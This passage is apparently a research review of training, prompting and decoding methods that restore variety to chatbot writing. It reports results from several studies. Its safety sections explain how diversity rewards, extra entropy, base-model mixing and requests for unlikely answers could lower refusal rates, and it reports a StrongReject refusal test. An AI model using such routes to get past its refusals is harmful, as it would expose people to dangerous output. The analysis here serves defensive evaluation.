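Doubling λ from its ordinary value replaces each answer's probability under ordinary RLHF with its square root, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. The ratio λ/β therefore acts as a temperature on whole answers instead of single tokens. Raising it keeps the answers in the same order of probability, so a cliché that was the most likely answer remains so, but the model gives it less often.

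The extra weight also helps preserve disagreement among raters. In the earlier example of tea and coffee, 70% of raters preferred tea, but a model trained with ordinary RLHF at β = 0.1 suggested it 99.8% of the time. Raising λ to 1 lowered this to 65%, close to the raters' split.

Typicality bias adds α ln π_ref(y) to the true quality of an answer. Substituting this for the reward gives:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^((β+α)/λ) × exp(r_true(y)/λ)

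Setting λ = β + α makes the first exponent 1, which cancels the sharpening, but it also divides true quality by a larger number. The table uses the same three jokes, with starting probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, but now joke C is better than the others by 0.2. β is 0.1 in every row.

| Raters and setting | Joke A | Joke B | Joke C (best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased raters, λ = 0.1 | 22% | 13% | 65% |
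| Biased raters (α = 0.4), λ = 0.1 | 87% | 7% | 7% |
| Biased raters (α = 0.4), λ = 0.5 | 46% | 27% | 27% |

The larger entropy weight keeps joke C from nearly disappearing, but the model still tells it much less often than if the raters had been unbiased. In principle, a developer could instead keep λ at 0.1 and restore the first row exactly by lowering β to λ − α, which here is −0.3. A negative β would push the model away from its reference model, towards text on which the reward model is less reliable.

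Correcting the typicality bias that Zhang and colleagues estimated would take only a small change. α is about 0.0057 for a whole answer of 100 tokens, so λ = 0.1057 would cancel it at β = 0.1. Slocum and colleagues used much larger values of λ, such as twice β for a set of stories about doctors. Most of the variety they gained must therefore come from flattening the model's preferences in general.

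They tested a DPO version of the method on Mistral-7B-Instruct and compared it with ordinary DPO at various temperatures. The new method matched or beat ordinary temperature sampling on all nine combinations of diversity and quality measures, and it beat every other sampling method they tried on six of them. Very large values of λ still reduced quality, but the answers rarely became nonsense. Nonsense was more common in the small model that Xiao and colleagues rewarded for entropy without keeping it close to a reference model.

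### Learning from different writing

Developers can also change the examples a model imitates. Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned ChatGPT on individual authors' work, and even expert readers came to favor its writing, partly because the training removed clichés that had made its prose recognizable. This is strong evidence that chatbot prose doesn't have to be bland, and *HumorGen*'s gains from better joke examples suggest the same. But imitating one author well is a narrow kind of originality, and the readers compared individual passages, so the result doesn't show whether the model's ideas became more varied.

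CreativeInstruct teaches an aligned model to imitate its base version in parts of its answers. Sahu and colleagues generated 12,000 answers to writing prompts with a method that switches between a base model and its aligned version from token to token. They marked the passages that came from the base model, then fine-tuned the aligned model on the marked text. The fine-tuned model inserts the markers itself and runs without the base model.

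For Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the Vendi score of stories from 2.91 to 4.75, and people judged the new stories more creative than the original model's in 70.3% of comparisons. The new stories also scored higher on a reward model for writing quality, but they fit their prompts less well. The largest model tested, Qwen3 32B, became more diverse but scored lower on all four quality measures.

*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation (2026)* starts with the base model, before alignment, and continues training it on creative writing. This doesn't preserve the ability to follow instructions, so the method restores it by adding back an adjustable share of the difference between the weights of the original aligned and base models. That difference also includes any safety training the aligned model received, so adding back less of it could weaken refusals as well as instruction-following.

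### Effects on safety

Ismayilzada and colleagues give the clearest warning, having noticed that CrPO models were more likely to write unsafe or toxic answers, even when the prompt didn't ask for them. They did not measure how often this happened. The data may have caused this rather than the creativity weights, because it included tests of malevolent creativity, in which a good answer is a harmful idea. They advise against using the models where safety is critical and propose releasing them only under a licence agreement.

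The main evaluations of DivPO, DARLING, CreativeInstruct, Creative Priming, and Chung and colleagues' weighting method cover diversity and quality but not safety. The same is true of Slocum and colleagues' method, although they used preference data meant to make an assistant both helpful and harmless. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, readers judged only style and writing quality.

The methods probably differ in how likely they are to reward harmful answers. DivPO can't choose a harmful answer as the winner if the reward model scores it too low for the good pool. Chung and colleagues' weighting doesn't change which answers win or lose. A multiplied reward offers less protection, because refusals tend to resemble each other. Suppose DARLING compares seven similar refusals, each with a quality of 0.9, and one harmful answer with a quality of 0.2. Each refusal earns 0.9 × 1/7 = 0.13 and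 the harmful answer earns 0.2, so training makes the harmful answer more likely. This wouldn't happen if the reward model gave harmful answers a score of zero.

Extra entropy has a similar problem. If a model has only two possible replies to a harmful request and refuses 99% of the time, doubling λ lowers this to about 91%. Creative Priming doesn't change the answering model's weights, so its safety training stays in place, but the added guidance could still lead it to answer requests it would otherwise refuse.

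One way to reduce these risks is to reward diversity only on harmless prompts:

reward = quality × diversity^g

A developer or a classifier sets g to 1 for a harmless prompt and 0 for any other. When g is 0, the diversity factor becomes 1 and the reward depends only on quality. The entropy method can be adapted in the same way by raising λ on harmless prompts and keeping it equal to β elsewhere. A separate check could give zero reward to any unsafe answer, since even a harmless request for a story can lead to one.

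No published study appears to have tested this. Chung and colleagues and Sahu and colleagues tried a rough version of the idea by training only on writing prompts, but their main results don't show how the models respond to harmful requests. Limiting the prompts may not contain the effect, because training on one kind of request can change a model's behaviour on others. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency (2025)* found that fine-tuning a Mistral model on Dolly, a general instruction dataset, made its answers to harmful requests more toxic on average. The classifier would also have to distinguish a request for a crime novel from a request for help with a crime. If it treated all dark fiction as harmful, the method wouldn't help the stories that most need unusual villains.

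A useful experiment would be to train three copies of a model on the same prompts: one with a quality reward, one with a diversity reward on every prompt, and one with a diversity reward only on harmless prompts. Researchers would then need to send each harmful request many times, because a model that complies 1% of the time will usually pass a test that sends each request once, but has a 63% chance of complying at least once in a hundred attempts.

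## Prompting and decoding methods that recover diversity

Most chatbot users can't retrain the model, but they can change their prompts. Developers can also change how words are picked from the model's probabilities. Neither approach changes the model's weights, so testing them helps show whether post-training removes the variety in a model's output or only stops it from appearing by default.

### Temperature and random seeds

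The simplest method is to raise the temperature, which flattens the probabilities of the next token. This works if good alternatives still have a reasonable share of the probability. But suppose a model completing "time is a" gives "river" a probability of 98.9% and "loom" 0.1%, and spreads the last 1% evenly over 1,000 words that make no sense. At temperature 2, "river" falls to 24% and "loom" rises to 0.8%, but about three-quarters of the answers are nonsense. A program can discard the nonsense words first, but "river" still appears 97% of the time at this temperature.

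Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Improving Diversity in Language Models* that lowering the temperature can improve quality, but raising it often fails to widen the range of good answers unless developers trained the model to cover that range.

There is less human evidence on temperature than is commonly assumed. Peeperkorn and colleagues gave Llama 2-Chat 70B the prompt "Write a story" at seven temperatures from 0.001 to 2, and 36 people rated 31 of the stories on five-point scales. For each one-point rise in temperature, novelty ratings rose by about 0.31 and incoherence ratings, which measured how hard a story was to follow, rose by 0.24. The researchers call the correlation with incoherence the stronger one because their statistical model explained more of the variation in those ratings. But the estimates show only that higher temperature trades some coherence for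 novelty, and don't show incoherence growing faster than novelty.

"Novelty" here meant difference from the model's most likely story. The program chose only among the 50 most likely tokens, and without that limit, stories generated at the highest temperatures would probably have been much less coherent. In a separate analysis of 100 stories per temperature, higher temperatures produced unusual stories sooner, but few that lower temperatures couldn't also produce.

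Temperature adds a little randomness at every word, although a story may need only one unusual decision at the start. In *Roll the Dice & Look Before You Leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) put the randomness into the input instead, a method they call seed-conditioning. They put a random string before each training example. To get a new answer, they gave the trained model a new random string, and the model could then pick its most likely token at every step. On small artificial puzzles, this worked as well as temperature and sometimes better. These puzzles only loosely resemble creative work. The model also has to learn to use the strings, so pasting random characters into an ordinary chatbot isn't the same method.

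### Asking for five jokes instead of one

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed typicality bias as a cause of mode collapse, also proposed verbalized sampling, a remedy that changes only the prompt by asking for several responses with their probabilities. In their example, a model asked five times for a joke about coffee gives the same one each time: "Why did the coffee file a police report? Because it got mugged!" When asked for five jokes with their probabilities, it gives five different ones, including one about a cold brew taking a gap year.

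A model that always gives its most likely reply will tell the same joke each time it is asked for one. It will offer some variety when asked for five, because a list of five identical jokes would be an unlikely reply. Zhang and colleagues argue that also asking for each answer's probability helps further, because the model then approximates the mix of answers it learned in pretraining.

The stated probabilities don't match how often the model tells each joke when asked for one. In the coffee example, they range from 7% to 18%, and the list doesn't include the mugging joke, which the model had just told five times out of five.

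The main experiments covered poems, stories and jokes, with 100 prompts for each, and tested several models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model produced 30 answers per prompt, in lists of five if the method used lists. The table shows the average cosine distance between answers, multiplied by 100, and people's ratings of pairs of answers, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

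| Task and measure | One answer per request | List of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, distance | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories, distance | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes, distance | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Poems, human rating | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, human rating | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, human rating | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Measured by the distance between outputs, verbalized sampling made stories 1.6 times as diverse as direct prompting did, and jokes 2.1 times as diverse. Zhang and colleagues also report a 25.7% improvement in human evaluation scores, which rated diversity rather than quality. That figure appears to come from the poems alone. The scores rose about 12% for stories and 64% for jokes.

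The quality scores came from an AI judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and nobody asked people whether the jokes were funnier or the stories better. The judge scored the verbalized answers about one point lower out of 100 for poems and jokes and three points lower for stories. When the prompt also asked the model to think step by step first, the poems became more varied and the judge scored them slightly higher.

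The distance scores also can't show whether two users would get different lists. If a model gave the same list of five jokes six times, the 30 jokes would form 435 pairs, and 360 of those pairs (83%) would still consist of two different jokes. A million users who each ask for five jokes could therefore all receive nearly the same five, and many would repeat the first one on the list.

### How much the probabilities add

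Just asking for five jokes produced about nine-tenths of the improvement on both measures in the table. For stories, however, human raters saw almost no benefit from asking for a plain list, but a clear benefit when the prompt also asked for probabilities. The story comparison needs repeating because it used only 30 pairs of stories per method, all written by DeepSeek R1.

In a simulation of people deciding how much to give to charity, a program picked one reply from the model's list at each turn. Donations matched those of real people better when the program gave each reply an equal chance than when it used the stated probabilities. The largest gap between the cumulative distributions of simulated and real donations was 0.20 with equal chances, 0.25 with the stated probabilities, and 0.39 with direct prompting. The first two versions also differed in whether the model chose the length of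 the list, so this isn't a clean test of the probabilities. An application could pick replies the same way, so the user wouldn't have to read five answers.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reported less favourable results for verbalized sampling, comparing it with a plain request for all possible answers to simple questions. The table shows the coverage scores for both methods when models could give up to 100 answers.

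| Prompt | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request for all answers | 92.4% | 92.8% |
| Same request, with probabilities | 93.8% | 87.2% |
| Original verbalized-sampling prompt | 89.3% | 77.6% |

They left verbalized sampling out of their main experiments because it did about as well as the plain request or worse. A list is the natural reply to a question with many known answers, so asking for probabilities too may add little. Zhang and colleagues found much the same on questions such as "Name a US state", where models covered 10% of the valid answers when asked for one at a time, 64% when asked for lists and 67% when asked for lists with probabilities.

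Zhang and colleagues report that larger models benefit more. On poems, this held for Gemini but not for GPT with the standard prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro's diversity score rose by 14.8 points and the smaller Gemini model's by 6.2, while GPT-4.1's rose by 4.6, less than GPT-4.1 mini's 6.4. When the prompt also asked for step-by-step thinking, GPT-4.1 gained far more than GPT-4.1 mini.

### The safety test

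Asking a model for several different answers might get around its refusals, since one of the answers could be harmful. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 353 harmful prompts from StrongReject, a benchmark with its own automatic judge. They tested six models: two versions of Claude and four models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Alibaba.

| Prompting method | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Direct request | 98.22% |
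| List of answers | 97.20% |
| Verbalized sampling, standard | 97.45% |
| Verbalized sampling, thinking first | 97.81% |
| Verbalized sampling, over several turns | 97.91% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't compromise safety. The standard version lowered the refusal rate by 0.77 percentage points, or about nine failures per 353 prompts instead of six. The refusal rates of individual models varied by more than that, so the difference could be noise. Asking for a plain list did slightly worse, which suggests that any added risk comes from requesting several answers, not from the probabilities. When a model refused, it often did so in several ways. When asked about starting a forest fire, for example, a model gave one flat refusal and other replies that explained the danger or appealed to the user to protect the forest.

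This is better evidence than most of the training methods for diversity have, but it covers only openly harmful requests. A harder case is the variant Zhang and colleagues use to increase diversity further, which requests only answers with probabilities below some threshold, such as 1%. If a refusal is by far the most likely reply to a harmful request, asking for unlikely replies in effect means asking for something other than a refusal. The reported safety results don't separate out this variant.

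### Letting the base model choose some of the words

If the base model has more variety and the aligned model writes better answers, a program could use both. Wang and colleagues do this with Base-Aligned Model Collaboration (BACo), in which two models take turns within a single answer. Their best version works as follows:

1. The aligned model writes the first token.
2. At each later word, if the next token is likely to be punctuation or formatting, the aligned model writes it.
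3. Otherwise, the program checks the base model's most likely next token. If its probability is below a threshold, γ, the base model writes the next word. If not, the aligned model does.
4. The answer can end only where ending is the aligned model's most likely choice.

The base model therefore picks the next word where it is least certain, which is often where several continuations make sense. Suppose γ is 0.2, the answer so far is "This summer you could visit the", and the base model's top choice has a probability of 8%. Because 8% is below γ, the base model picks the next word. If it picks "Grand", it may then give "Canyon" a probability of 95%, so the aligned model picks the word after "Grand". Raising γ means the base model picks more of the words.

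Wang and colleagues tested BACo with Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B on chat requests and stories. They report a 21.3% joint improvement in diversity and quality over the best competing method that needs no training. Four expert annotators also compared BACo with the aligned model alone.

| Human judgement | NoveltyBench, aligned | NoveltyBench, BACo | WildChat, aligned | WildChat, BACo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
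| Quality (1 to 5) | 2.83 | 4.04 | 3.44 | 3.83 |
| More diverse | 21.0% | 79.0% | 36.1% | 63.9% |
| More creative | 20.4% | 79.6% | 38.2% | 61.8% |

This is some of the strongest human evidence for any of these methods, because the annotators found BACo's answers better and more creative as well as more varied. A reward model had scored the aligned model and BACo about equally for quality (5.93 and 5.85), so its scores apparently didn't capture something the annotators valued. But there were only four annotators, and they agreed only modestly about diversity. On WildChat, BACo's advantage was also larger for format (73%) than for content (58%).

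The exact rule for switching between models may matter less than mixing in a base model. A version that switched at random scored nearly as well as the best rule on the researchers' overall measure of the trade-off between diversity and quality (0.451 against 0.474), although more of its added variety was in wording. A mixture of two aligned models scored only 0.014, so the useful variety evidently came from the base model.

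BACo needs the base model's weights, which most leading companies don't release. It also keeps both models in memory. Wang and colleagues' prototype took 23 seconds per answer, compared with 10 for the aligned model alone. With high values of γ, answers sometimes stopped too early.

It is still unclear whether the base model introduces unsafe text. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that more diversity might amplify harmful output and advise using BACo with content filters, but their main evaluations don't include harmful requests. Having the aligned model write the first token offers some protection, because a refusal often starts there. However, if that token is "I", the next word could be "can't" or "would", and the base model may write it if it is uncertain. As with the training methods, a developer could turn off the extra diversity for requests that a classifier flags, in this case by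 setting γ to 0 so that the aligned model writes every word.

### Deleted or only hidden

Two of these papers seem to contradict each other on whether diversity can be recovered without changing the training. Karouzos and colleagues conclude from their study of Olmo 3 that the loss of diversity "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", while Zhang and colleagues conclude that prompting alone can recover much of the lost diversity.

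Most of the disagreement comes from differences in what each team asked the model to do. Karouzos and colleagues gave a model the same prompt sixteen times, with or without its written reasoning, but didn't ask for several answers in one reply. Their results show that the answers to a given prompt have become more alike, and that dropping the reasoning usually doesn't make them more varied. They don't rule out that a different prompt would.

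Zhang and colleagues changed the prompt. They tested the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model on poems after each stage of training, using the same distance score as before. The base model scored 45.4.

| Stage | One poem per request | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 20.8 | about 30 |
| After DPO | 10.8 | about 30 |

After DPO, verbalized sampling reached 66.8% of the base model's diversity score, while direct prompting reached 23.8%. DPO halved the variety of poems requested one at a time but barely affected the variety of poems requested in lists, so in this model it seems to have made variety harder to elicit rather than removed it. Even with verbalized sampling, the score had already dropped from the base model's 45 to about 30 by the end of SFT. Some of that drop may be permanent, and some may come from the model writing fewer failed or incoherent poems.

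The 66.8% figure compares amounts of variety and doesn't mean that two-thirds of the base model's poems came back. An aligned model could produce a varied list without recovering any of the ideas that training had suppressed. To test whether those ideas had returned, researchers could collect good, unusual poems from the base model and measure how likely the aligned model is to write something similar under each kind of prompt.

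A model can also describe variety that it doesn't produce. *CogGym* (2026), a benchmark that compares models with people on psychology experiments, had Gemini 3.1 Pro answer each question ten times and, separately, predict how people's answers would be distributed. On text experiments, the median distance from the real human answers was 0.29 for the repeated answers and 0.11 for the prediction. Some of the gap arises because ten answers give only a rough picture of a distribution, and the paper also notes that the two methods measure different things. The result suggests that post-training leaves a lot of knowledge about variety in place, though a model that knows people give many different answers may not be able to write many good poems.

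Some variety seems to be recoverable from the base model but not through prompting alone. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) describes putting some of the base model's original layers (the successive stages of the network) back into a post-trained model. On questions with many valid answers, this increased diversity in three model families while keeping precision high. It also added to the gains from verbalized sampling, a prompting method.

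Post-training probably hides much of a model's variety and removes some of it, in proportions that depend on the training and the task. Users who ask for one joke and take the first reply benefit little from the hidden variety. Developers could have the chatbot write several jokes out of sight and show one at random, which takes more computing time but doesn't require users to know a special prompt.
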